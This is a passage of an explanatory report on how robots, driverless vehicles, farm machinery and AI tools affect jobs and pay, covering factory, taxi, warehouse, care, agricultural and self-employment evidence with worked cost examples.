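Suppose a floor-cleaning robot costs $50,000 and lasts five years, repairs and software cost $6,000 a year, and a worker spends half an hour a day filling its tank and freeing it from corners. American janitors earn about $18.60 an hour on average, and payroll taxes and benefits might raise the employer's cost to $22. The table compares this case with one in a country where an hour of labour costs $5. All the amounts except the janitors' average pay are invented.

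| Yearly cost of the robot | Labour at $22 an hour | Labour at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price spread over five years | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Repairs and software | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Supervision, half an hour a day | $4,000 | $900 |
| Total | $20,000 | $16,900 |
| Cleaning it must replace to break even | 2.5 hours a day | 9.3 hours a day |

A floor-washing robot might replace 12 hours of cleaning a day at an American airport that washes floors around the clock, saving $96,000 a year in pay. A small care home with two hours of floors to wash each day would lose about $4,000 a year on the same robot. Interest on the purchase would make both results slightly worse.

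If the robot saves five cleaners half an hour each, their wages for that time would cover its cost, but the employer gains nothing unless it also shortens their shifts or gives them more to clean.

### What industrial robots did to factory regions

Industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and lift in factories, have the longest record. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. To avoid mistaking a local slump for the effect of robots, they predicted each American industry's use of robots from the same industry's use of them in Europe.

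One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and pay by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42 percent, because other regions gain from cheaper goods. The national employment estimate is equivalent to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, by Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner, uses a similar method to study Germany between 1994 and 2014. Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, but the robots had no effect on total employment. Each robot eliminated about two factory jobs, and growth in service jobs made up for the loss. Most people already working in the factories stayed with their employer, often in a different role. The factories cut jobs by hiring fewer young people.

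The countries probably differ because German unions and works councils, which represent employees inside a firm, could accept lower pay growth in return for job security. American employers could lay people off more easily. Labour's share of income still fell in the German regions with the most robots.

These results may not hold in a hotel or a care home, because engineers design factories around robots, and a welding arm does far more work in a year than a robot vacuum.

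### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are now a small but real business. The world had about 8,000 in 2025, mostly in China and the United States, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

Those 4,000 cars provide more than 500,000 trips a week, according to the investment research firm Sacra (2026), or about 125 per car. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour, or 80 a week, Waymo does the work of roughly 6,250 drivers. With 20,000 equally busy cars, it would do the work of about 31,000. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, so the number of displaced drivers is smaller.

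The cost of the car is no longer the main obstacle to driverless taxis. The IEA reports that Waymo has cut the cost of each car from over $100,000 to about $70,000, and that the Chinese company Baidu says it can build one for under $30,000. Spread over five years, $70,000 comes to $14,000 a year for a car that does the work of about one and a half drivers.

A robotaxi ride still costs more than ordinary ride-hailing in both countries. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Robotaxi companies also pay for control centres, maintenance and expansion into new cities. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter.

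Waymo still needs people to run its fleet. Its remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took ten minutes, this would be full-time work for about 50 people. Providing the same 4.08 million rides would take about 3,900 full-time drivers at two trips an hour. Cleaning, charging, repairs and roadside help need many more people than remote assistance does.

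Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston tried to count all these roles in a 2024 study, using observations of commercial services and interviews with 27 experts. Their models suggest that replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent and leave a better-paid mix of jobs (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). Some former Lyft drivers already clean and service Waymo's cars (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). But depot work may not suit people who drove because they could choose their own hours.

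### What has happened to drivers' pay

Most ride-hailing drivers are contractors, so they lose work through longer waits between trips rather than layoffs. In the fourth quarter of 2025, drivers in five robotaxi cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) completed 5.3 percent fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, according to data from Gridwise, whose app tracks drivers' earnings (Quartz, 2026). Trips per hour also fell nationally, by a little over half as much, so robotaxis can't explain the whole decline. Hourly pay before expenses fell in three of the five cities but rose nationwide (Gridwise, 2026).

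More recent figures are better for some drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers the two years to the second quarter of 2026. In San Francisco, the typical price of a ride stayed at $16.95, while the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Drivers there earned 16 percent more per quarter. In Los Angeles, the platforms' percentage of the fare fell by only 3.3 percent. Drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data in Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026).

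One plausible explanation is that Uber and Lyft gave up part of their fee in San Francisco to keep drivers. They couldn't protect pay that way for long, because they have only $1.64 a trip left to give. The 16 percent figure may also overstate the gain. If occasional drivers quit, average earnings rise even if nobody's pay improves, and two years of inflation reduce what the money buys. Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities.

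The effect may also depend on who assigns the rides. In Atlanta and Austin, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber, so Uber decides which trips go to human drivers. Research described by the UCLA Anderson Review suggests that adding driverless cars to a fleet can hurt or help human drivers, depending on how the platform assigns rides. A union of Atlanta drivers says Waymo is lowering their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*), but this is the union's view, not a measurement. A stronger test would compare drivers' hours inside and outside Waymo's service area in the same city.

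### Driverless trucks

The financial case for driverless trucks is stronger than for taxis. American rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift, while a driverless truck does not have to stop for rest. The first driverless trucks began commercial work on US public roads in 2025. According to the IEA, up to a quarter of the trucks sold for trips between freight hubs in the United States, Europe and China could be driverless by 2035. Because trucks last many years, the driverless share of trucks on the road would be much smaller.

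Driverless trucks threaten long-distance driving first. City deliveries involve more varied routes, and someone still has to load and unload. Long-haul drivers could switch to local work, but might then compete with others doing the same. Too few driverless trucks are running to have a visible effect on drivers' average pay. The IEA regards automated highway driving as more mature than automated city driving. Waymo's freeway ban shows that highways also produce rare events, though it concerns different vehicles and software.

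### Warehouses

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these robots slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who still picks out the items but no longer has to walk to them.

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033 while the company sold about twice as many products. A highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, already needed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have without the machines. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture of its plans.

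Under such a plan, all current workers could keep their jobs. The loss would fall on people who would have applied later, as it has in German factories and American offices. It would be largest in towns where a warehouse is the easiest place to find work without a degree.

Robots also change the injury risks for workers who keep their jobs. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries than its conventional ones but 77 percent more minor ones, probably because workers walk and lift less but repeat the same movements faster.

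Employers can monitor workers more closely without using robots. When France's data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023, it described scanners that logged idle spells of ten minutes or more and flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart. A worker under such a system keeps her job and her hours but has less freedom to pause, a change that pay and employment statistics do not record.

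### Shops and restaurants

Self-checkout lets one attendant watch six tills, but it makes theft and scanning mistakes more likely. Dollar General, an American discount chain, removed self-checkout from about 12,000 stores in 2024 for that reason. In the cost test, stolen goods count towards the machine's yearly cost.

Fast-food chains have also both expanded and cut back automated voice ordering at drive-throughs. McDonald's ended a trial with IBM at more than 100 restaurants in 2024. Taco Bell had software taking orders at more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, when its technology chief told The Wall Street Journal that people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. Customers had posted videos of the system getting orders wrong, including one of a man asking for 18,000 cups of water.

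Even when voice ordering works, it may not eliminate a whole job, because the employee who takes orders often also handles payment and pours drinks. As with receptionists, a busy site with several people taking orders can cut staff more easily than a small one.

Less visible machines can save more hours. Walmart said in 2024 that it would put digital price labels in 2,300 stores by 2026. It said price changes that used to take an employee two days would take minutes, leaving staff more time for customers. A store could also use the time saved to schedule fewer staff hours.

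### Care

The best study of service robots and staffing is *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, which uses a 2017 survey of Japanese nursing homes. The robots included lifting aids and bed sensors that alert staff when a resident tries to get up. Some regions subsidised robots more generously than others, so the researchers could compare homes that were more and less likely to buy them for reasons unrelated to the homes' own finances.

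Care homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, possibly because they worked fewer night shifts or had a lighter load. A 2025 follow-up by the same researchers tracked homes over time and again found more staff and better retention in homes with robots, especially monitoring robots. Robots did a larger share of some routine tasks, and care workers put more effort into direct contact with residents.

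The follow-up shows that robots and staffing rose together, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other. Japan also has a severe shortage of care workers, so a home that saves some labour can use it to fill staffing gaps. Homes in a country with plenty of applicants and a tight care budget might cut hours instead.

James Wright, an anthropologist who spent months in a Japanese care home, gives a less favourable account in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Other robots added to the work because they needed supervision. Both accounts can be right, since a sensor can save time by preventing needless night checks even if a lifting machine may take extra time to use.

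Monitoring has spread much further than robots in US home care. A 2016 federal law requires electronic records of when and where a carer works if Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for the visit. Many carers use a phone app that records their location. They still do all the care themselves, including washing and lifting, and have to record the visit as well.

### Humanoid robots at work

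Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, so in principle they can use buildings and tools made for people. Companies show them folding laundry and tidying kitchens, but a demonstration may be the best of many attempts, or a person may be steering the robot remotely. The paid work that companies had documented these robots doing by the end of 2025 was much narrower.

A robot called Digit moves plastic crates from wheeled robots to a conveyor belt at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Its maker, Agility Robotics, announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved 100,000 crates there. That is roughly 280 per working day over about a year and a half. A person moving three crates a minute could move 280 in an hour and a half.

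The robotics company Figure ran humanoid robots in a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months, where they loaded metal sheets for welding. It reported about 1,250 hours of running time, roughly 60 percent of the hours a full-time employee works in a year. The job involved handling a few kinds of object in a fixed place, much like the work of older factory robots.

Homes are much less orderly. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid called Neo, and said a remote operator could guide it through chores it had not learned. Over three years, that price works out to under $7,000 a year, far less than a full-time cleaner or carer earns. Reliability is therefore a bigger barrier than cost. The remote operator could also live in a country with much lower wages, so home cleaners might have to compete with workers abroad before any robot can do their job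 alone.

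## Farm work in rich and poor countries

Robots still work poorly in kitchens and care homes, but machines replaced most American farm workers decades ago. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that farming employed 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000. The number of tractors rose from 920,000 in 1930 to 4.7 million in 1960, while the number of horses and mules fell from 18.7 million to 3 million.

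Most people who left farming found work in growing factories, shops and offices. Among families who kept their farms, household income rose from below the national average to nearly $8,000 above it by 2002, and 93 percent of these families had income from outside the farm. Those figures leave out the hired hands and tenants who had already left farming.

### Which tasks machines do, and why strawberries are hard

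Machines work best on crops that ripen all at once and can take rough handling. A combine harvester cuts and threshes a wheat field in one pass. By the late 1960s, farms in the United States routinely harvested cotton, sugar beets and canning tomatoes by machine. People still pick most fresh fruit and many vegetables, prune trees and vines, and pull the weeds that grow between lettuces.

A strawberry plant carries ripe and unripe berries at the same time, so pickers return to the same row many times in a season. A robot has to find each ripe berry and pick it without bruising it, leaving the others. Stavros Vougioukas, an engineer interviewed by the University of California, Davis, thinks leaves are the greatest obstacle, because a robot can't pick fruit that its cameras can't see. Speed is another obstacle, and he gives the example of a machine that costs $250,000 and picks only as fast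 as one or two people. Spread over five years, the machine would cost $50,000 a year, while two pickers at an assumed $20 an hour would cost $40,000 for a 1,000-hour season.

Strawberry growers have good reason to keep trying picking robots. In a simplified teaching budget from Agriculture in the Classroom, labour accounts for about $62,000 of the $122,000 it costs to grow a hectare of strawberries, and the profit is about $9,400. Cutting labour costs by 15 percent would roughly double that profit. But a robot that missed 30 percent of the fruit would leave about $40,000 worth in the field, so a crew would still have to pick what it missed.

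Companies have been promising fast strawberry robots for years. In 2022 the start-up Tortuga said its machines were close to matching human pickers, with 95 percent accuracy, though crews still followed to pick what was left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s strawberry fields may not be forever. Could robots help?* (2022). The Israeli company DailyRobotics planned to launch in California in April 2026 and claimed its machine picked two to three times as fast as a person, according to AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*. Robots that only carry full trays to the edge of the field are an easier step. They save pickers the walk, so those paid by the tray could earn more.

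### The tomato harvester

Tomatoes were once as hard to mechanise as strawberries. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder, and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, spent more than a decade on the problem at UC Davis, and early prototypes turned the fruit to juice. They succeeded by changing the tomato as well as the machine. Hanna bred a tough variety that came off the stem easily, and its lack of flavour mattered little in ketchup (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015, *From Ketchup to California Cuisine*).

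Machines picked 0.5 percent of the tomato crop in 1961, 20 percent in 1965, 70 percent in 1966 and more than 90 percent in 1968, according to Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*. The harvester was expensive and paid off only on large fields. In its first five years, 4,428 of 5,000 tomato growers went out of business and an estimated 32,000 farm workers lost their jobs, Carlisle-Cummins reports. A larger crop also created jobs sorting tomatoes and working in canneries, which may have made up for much of the lost field work, though not necessarily for the same people.

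Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that society's gross return on developing the tomato harvester was around 1,000 percent. The project would still have been highly worthwhile after repaying the pickers' lost wages in full. The pickers received no compensation and had no union to demand it.

### When the Bracero programme ended

The tomato harvester spread so suddenly because growers lost their workforce. The Bracero programme, which began in 1942, let American employers hire Mexican workers on temporary contracts. At its height it supplied almost half a million seasonal farm workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, mainly to raise pay and create jobs for American farm workers.

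Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether that happened. They used state records from government archives to compare states that had relied on braceros with states that had not. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers on average. Wages should have risen fastest in those states if the policy had worked, but they rose at about the same pace as in states with few braceros, and more slowly than in states with none. Employment of American seasonal workers did not grow faster there either.

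Growers adjusted by buying machines or producing less. Tomato growers in California bought harvesters that had been available for several years, while Ohio, which the change did not affect, had no similar jump in adoption. Lettuce, asparagus, strawberries and many other crops had no suitable machine. Clemens and colleagues examined six such crops, and production of five fell substantially and stayed lower.

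Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, argues that the data are too poor for the study to detect an effect on wages or jobs. This objection is serious for the wage result, because errors in the records could hide a real rise in wages. It matters less for tomatoes, where the spread of machines is easy to see.

Average farm wages could also hide gains in particular crops. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) reports the economist Donald Wise's estimate that the end of the programme raised winter melon workers' wages by 67 percent and brought more Americans into the work. Melon production fell by 23 percent and total employment by 22 percent. So a labour shortage may raise wages where growers have no machine to buy, but fewer workers will have jobs.

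### Milking robots, laser weeders and driverless tractors

The table covers three newer machines. The milking figures come from McFadden and Raff (2026), *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture. The cost of laser weeding comes from the growers' association Western Growers (2024), the number of weeders from *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2026), and the information on the sprayer from Robotics and Automation News (2025).

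| Machine | Use so far | Cost | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking robot | 3–4 percent of US dairy farms and 6 percent of US milk in 2021 | $2,900–$4,000 per cow to buy, $357–$500 per cow a year to maintain | Milking time |
| Laser weeder | More than 150 machines in 14 countries | About $660 per hectare | Hand weeding |
| John Deere's camera-guided sprayer | About 2 million hectares in 2025 | $2.50–$12 per hectare | Weedkiller |

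A cow walks into a milking robot's stall when she chooses, drawn by feed. A robotic arm cleans her teats, locates them with lasers or similar sensors and attaches the cups. One robot serves 50 to 70 cows.

Among farms with 150 to 499 cows, those with milking robots spent $1.17 on paid labour per hundredweight of milk (about 45 kilograms), against $2.10 on those without. For a typical robot farm in that group, with 264 cows, the difference is about $57,000 a year, roughly the pay of one and a half farm workers. But 264 cows need at least four robots, which cost $80,000 or more a year to maintain, so savings on hired labour alone can't justify the purchase. Extra milk and savings in the family's own time have to make up the rest. McFadden and Raff estimate that robots raise a dairy's net returns by 13 percent, after allowing for differences between farms that buy them and farms that don't.

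In the United States, milking robots have so far replaced farm families' own work more than the work of hired milkers. Hired immigrants do nearly all the milking on farms with more than 350 cows. Large farms have been slower to buy robots because they would have to rebuild their milking parlours and already spend little on labour per unit of milk, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Rotating parlours with robotic arms would threaten hired milkers more directly, since each needs one operator instead of four to six, but probably fewer than ten American farms had one in 2024.

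**Laser weeders.** The vegetable grower Braga Fresh bought a $1.2 million machine that uses cameras to tell weeds from crops and lasers to kill the weeds. The farm still sends a crew through after the machine, and together they cost $550 an acre, 39 percent less than the $900 for hand weeding given in slides from North Dakota State University (NDSU 2026). The slides compare the $900 with the cost of running the machine alone, $268 an acre, which suggests a saving of 70 percent. The farm now needs 54 hand weeders instead of 75, and it moved the other 21 to harvesting, where it was short of workers.

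Savings vary by crop. At another grower, Triangle Farms, laser weeding cut costs by 40 percent across four crops but made romaine lettuce more expensive to weed. According to the University of Arizona (2025), weeding machines remove 30 to 98 percent of weeds, depending on the machine and how weedy the field is.

Sprayers that spot weeds have spread much further, but they mostly save chemicals. Boyd's *Smart sprayers slash farm labor and herbicide costs* reports that a sprayer on one Californian nut farm paid for itself in a single season through lower herbicide use.

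Driverless tractors continue the gradual automation of tractor driving. By the late 2010s, automatic steering guided tractors, with a driver in the cab, over more than half the land planted with several major American crops. In 2022 John Deere introduced a tractor that can till a field with nobody on board. Someone still has to bring it to the field, refuel it and deal with breakdowns. A grain farm has little labour left to save, because one driver now does what once took many people and horses.

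These machines also create work for technicians and operators, though less than they remove. Braga Fresh uses two operators for its weeder. Some farms give their existing staff better jobs. According to Dairy Herd Management's *Embracing Innovation*, one large dairy with robots has moved people from milking to animal care. It has 300 cows per worker.

### Seasonal visa workers

American growers often say they buy machines because they can't find workers, and they are also hiring more people from abroad. The H-2A visa lets farms bring in seasonal workers when they can't recruit enough Americans. The government certified more than 250,000 H-2A jobs in the first half of fiscal 2026, a pace that would set a record, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *H-2A Program Usage Continues to Accelerate* (2026).

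Whether a farm is short of workers depends partly on what it pays. In 2025 the US Labor Department lowered the minimum wage rates for workers on H-2A visas. According to Wallace (2026), *Trump’s farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year*, the change moved about $2.5 billion a year from workers to growers. Spread over nearly 400,000 jobs, that is about $6,000 a year per job. A federal judge in California ruled the change illegal in August 2026. If the department does not replace the rule by 30 December, the earlier, higher rates will return.

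Wages also affect how soon farms adopt machines, as they do with cleaning robots. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* reports that a ready supply of immigrant workers gave American farms little reason to invest in labour-saving machines until fairly recently. Martin's *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?* (2024), published by a think tank that favours lower immigration, reports that research on such machines shrank in the 1970s, when more workers became available and activists sued over the use of public money. Low pay therefore gives migrant workers some protection from machines, but not enough to make up for the low pay itself. The Bracero evidence suggests that shutting them out would not do much for American farm workers either.

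Displacement of visa workers is hard to see in American data because a farm that buys a weeding machine requests fewer visas the next spring and lays nobody off. A man in Mexico who has come north every year isn't hired again, but he doesn't count as unemployed in the United States and generally can't claim unemployment benefits there. His household and the shops in his home town lose income. He can't vote in the country whose rules set his pay, while growers have influence there. In 2025 lawyers and lobbyists told farmers that the government could make foreign workers easier to hire and cheaper, with fewer protections, according to *How the Government’s Obligation to Keep Foreign Workers Safe Collided* (Blau, 2026).

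### Renting machines in India

Many smallholders in poor countries also work for neighbours at busy times. A farmer with one or two hectares can't afford a tractor but may be able to rent one for a few hours.

In *Mechanizing Agriculture*, Caunedo and Kala tested what happens when renting farm equipment gets cheaper. They worked with one of India's largest rental providers and gave rental vouchers to farmers chosen at random. The trial covered 6,650 farmers in 210 villages in the state of Karnataka and ran from May 2019 to the end of 2020, according to ATAI's *Vouchers to Help Farmers Access Rental Equipment Markets in India*.

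Those farmers used more machinery early in the season, when they prepared the land. They also hired less labour, but most of the reduction came in later stages that people still did by hand. Caunedo and Kala suggest that machines make the work more uniform, so hired workers need less supervision. Family members spend much of their time supervising, and they used some of the time they saved to earn more outside farming.

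Unlike in the task model, much of the lost work was in tasks the tractor did not do, so counting only the tasks it did would have missed those losses.

The trial is strong evidence about farming households, but it did not sample the labourers they hired, so it shows that farms hired less labour without showing what happened to those workers. They are often landless and among the poorest in a village. If they found building work nearby, they may have lost little income. If many farms rented machines at once, daily wages might fall for everyone who relies on field work. Part of the trial took place during the pandemic, when it was harder for labourers to travel, so the effects could differ in a normal year.

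### Forecasts and crop advice by phone

Many Indian farmers sow when the monsoon arrives. If the first rains stop for three weeks, the seedlings can die and the farmer has to buy seed again. With an accurate forecast, the farmer can decide whether to wait before sowing.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the rains would start, up to four weeks ahead, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. The forecasts correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's movement north, according to *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* by Precision Development, a non-profit that worked on the messages.

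In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31 to 52 percent of farmers said they had changed planting decisions, such as when to sow or which crop to grow, according to Agritimes' *Government Pilots AI-Based Local Monsoon Forecasting to Aid Kharif Sowing*. Some would probably have changed their plans anyway once they saw the rains were late. The 38 million are the people the ministry sent a message to, and some will not have read it.

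There is less evidence on income. The University of Chicago cites its own research in which early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes. That is a very large effect for a forecast, and it comes from a separate study, so the 38 million may not have gained as much. Better evidence may come from the state of Telangana, which is introducing AI forecasts as texts, voice notes and images so that farmers who can't read can use them. A research group will evaluate the service, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

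Crop advice is harder to deliver than a forecast because it depends on the soil, the pest and what the farmer can afford. Vota (2026) observes in *India Just Proved A Better Way to Build AgriTech Solutions* that apps offering advice on everything from soil to market prices rarely reach more than 50,000 users, whereas one forecast of the rains reached millions. Good trials that measure how AI advisers affect harvests or income are still lacking, so the best available evidence comes from older phone services with advice written by people. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) pooled trials from India and sub-Saharan Africa and found that this advice raised yields by about 4 percent. That gain is worthwhile for a service that costs very little per farmer, but it is too small to lift a family out of poverty.

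### Who keeps the gain from a bigger harvest

A farmer can grow more and earn less if other farms also grow more and the price falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a household harvests two tonnes of rice, eats one and sells the other for $200. A good forecast raises its harvest by 10 percent. If no other farm improves, the price holds and the household sells 1.2 tonnes for $240. If every farm in the region improves, the price might fall by 15 percent, and the household gets $204. A neighbour who grows the same amount but sells all of it would see her income fall from $400 to $374.

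The buyers gain in that case. Something similar happened with American tomatoes, where the harvester lowered growers' prices by an estimated $7 to $20 a ton. Growers who bought the machine early could profit before prices fell, while those who couldn't afford one had to accept the lower price with their old costs. In a poor country the buyers include landless labourers, who spend much of their income on food. But a trader who buys most of a village's crop and faces little competition may pay farmers less without charging shoppers less.

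Landowners can also take part of the gain. A tenant who gives the landlord half the crop keeps half of any increase, while one who pays a fixed rent keeps all of it until the lease ends, when the owner can ask for more.

The company that supplies the technology may also charge for it. John Deere charges a fee for its sprayer only when the machine saves the farmer money. This protects the farmer from a bad purchase, but Deere still sets the price. India's government sends its forecasts by text message, so no company takes a share of the extra harvest.

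Hired labourers have the weakest claim to the gains, since they own neither the crop nor the machine. A forecast can help them if it leads to a bigger harvest that needs more workers. A rented tractor can take away days of their work, and cheaper rice makes up for that only if they still earn enough to buy it.

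## Starting a business instead of finding a job

Some economists, companies and commentators expect AI to turn displaced workers into business owners, who, unlike employees, keep what the business earns. They argue that a clerk who loses her job can start a business instead of waiting for another employer to hire her, because software now does much of the marketing, bookkeeping and paperwork she would once have had to pay for.

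### The case for founders

Torsten Slok, the economist who credits AI with the growth of Philippine call centres, is also optimistic about new American companies. "As these firms scale, they will create jobs," he wrote in March 2026, as quoted in *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI would like governments to help more of these companies start, and its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes shared tools, financing and infrastructure for workers who want to start AI-powered businesses.

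The Federalist's opinion piece *How To Fuel An Entrepreneurship Revival To Save America* calls on governments to push banks into mentoring people starting small businesses, and to make private equity funds set aside money for start-ups. Its example is a man who made hot sauce in small batches at home. He knew his product well but had to ask other people about licences, accounts, payroll taxes and bank terms. A chatbot can now answer many of these questions for a few dollars a month.

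Laid-off Americans turned to self-employment during the pandemic, and applications to start a business reached 547,000 in July 2020, according to The Economist's *America has become an entrepreneur’s paradise*.

The argument holds even if the founders don't become rich. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) predicts more modest businesses that start faster or survive longer, not necessarily a wave of fast-growing companies. OpenAI estimates that at least four million Americans used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start or run a business, and that 71 percent of them already had one. Of those active owners, 12 percent worked in home and trade services, 11 percent in health and beauty, and 8 percent in food and hospitality. Together these sectors account for nearly 900,000 owners, many of them in the kind of work that displaced non-technical workers might take up.

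OpenAI sells the product, and its count shows only that owners use it. In a survey of new American business owners by the payroll company Gusto, half said AI made starting significantly faster or cheaper, but only 3 percent said they probably would not have started without it (*2026 New Business Formation*, 2026).

### Why firms exist, and how AI could shrink them

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why people work in firms. A restaurant owner could buy each evening's cooking from a different freelance cook, but she would have to find a cook every day, agree a price and check the quality. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. When they are high, it is cheaper to employ one cook and tell him what to do. As they fall, more work can move outside the firm.

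Palagashvili, the labour economist who testified to the Senate in July 2026, uses ride-hailing as an example in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026). Few people used to pay a stranger to drive them across town in a private car. Ratings and automatic payment made it easy, so millions of rides moved to drivers who are not employees.

AI may also lower the smallest size at which a business can cover its costs, which economists call the minimum efficient scale. As an invented example, suppose a self-employed bookkeeper wants to earn $60,000 a year and can handle 35 clients, who each pay $2,000. Advertising, a website and someone to answer the phone cost $24,000 a year, however many bookkeepers share them. If she pays for them alone, she earns $46,000.

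clients each bookkeeper needs = (income wanted + her share of overheads) ÷ fee per client

Working alone, she needs 42 clients, more than she can handle. With one partner she needs 36, which is still too many, and with two partners she needs 34, so the smallest workable firm has three people. If AI cuts the overheads to $4,000, she needs 32 clients and can work alone.

AI barely changes the same calculation for a self-employed house cleaner. She may spend $2,000 a year on advertising and answering calls, so AI can't save her more than that. Her income depends mainly on how many homes she can clean in a week and how far apart they are. Much the same is true of carers and gardeners. AI removes the biggest obstacle to self-employment for people who used to need office staff, but most non-technical workers outside clerical jobs never needed them.

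### What business filings show

An American who wants to hire staff, borrow in a business's name or set up a limited liability company needs an employer identification number from the tax authority. The Census Bureau counts the applications each month and estimates how many will lead to a firm with a payroll. People can apply and never start a business, and many freelancers never apply, so applications are an early but imperfect sign of new businesses.

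Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, the seventh month in a row above 500,000 (Duprey, 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*). The monthly average since January 2025 is about 70 percent higher than in 2018 and 2019. But only 34,131 of the October applicants, or 6.8 percent, said they planned to pay wages. The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of the October filings, about one in 18, to become employer firms within a year. The share is only a little higher over two years. Of the June 2026 filings, the Census Bureau (2026) projected that 41,042, or about one in 13, would become employer firms within eight quarters.

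Palagashvili looked at the filings the Census Bureau does not consider likely to lead to hiring. She compared four sectors where AI use is common (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) with construction and wholesale trade. She then checked the results against the government's monthly household survey, which asks self-employed people whether they have paid employees.

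| United States | More exposed to AI | Less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filings unlikely to lead to hiring, by sector, early 2024 to early 2026 | +26.8% | −0.4% |
| Solo self-employment, by sector, after 2024 | +7.9% | −2.1% |
| Solo self-employment in the ten most and ten least exposed occupations, 2022–23 to 2025 | +20% | about 0% |

Over the same two years, the exposed sectors gained people who work alone, but filings there that were likely to lead to hiring fell by 6.4 percent.

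The growth in solo self-employment did not reach the occupations where it would help most non-technical workers. The ten most exposed occupations in her comparison include management analysts, accountants and economists. Solo self-employment did not change in the ten least exposed, which include roofers, cement masons and dining-room attendants. The share of management analysts working for themselves without staff rose from 5.6 to 7.0 percent while total employment in the occupation kept growing. The increase therefore looks at least as much like consultants choosing to leave firms as workers losing their jobs.

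Call-centre agents and office clerks are also highly exposed to AI, but it is harder for them to work for themselves. Few customers would pay an independent agent to answer a question about a parcel, whereas a company may pay an independent consultant for a report. The most likely route into self-employment for agents and clerks is an arrangement like Klarna's, in which people answer chats remotely for a few hours a week. Household surveys would count many of these workers as solo self-employed, although a single client sets their terms.

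Palagashvili calls her results descriptive and says they don't establish that AI caused the change. Her interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, points out that remote work and freelancing were already spreading in the same sectors. Her comparison group is also weak, because high interest rates may have held down filings in construction. In her favour, the two groups of sectors moved roughly in parallel from 2015 until 2024, and two separate data sources show the same split.

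Her study doesn't estimate how many people are involved, but an upper limit would be 1.3 million, less than 1 percent of the country's workers. That assumes the total number of self-employed Americans, 16.6 million, grew by 7.9 percent.

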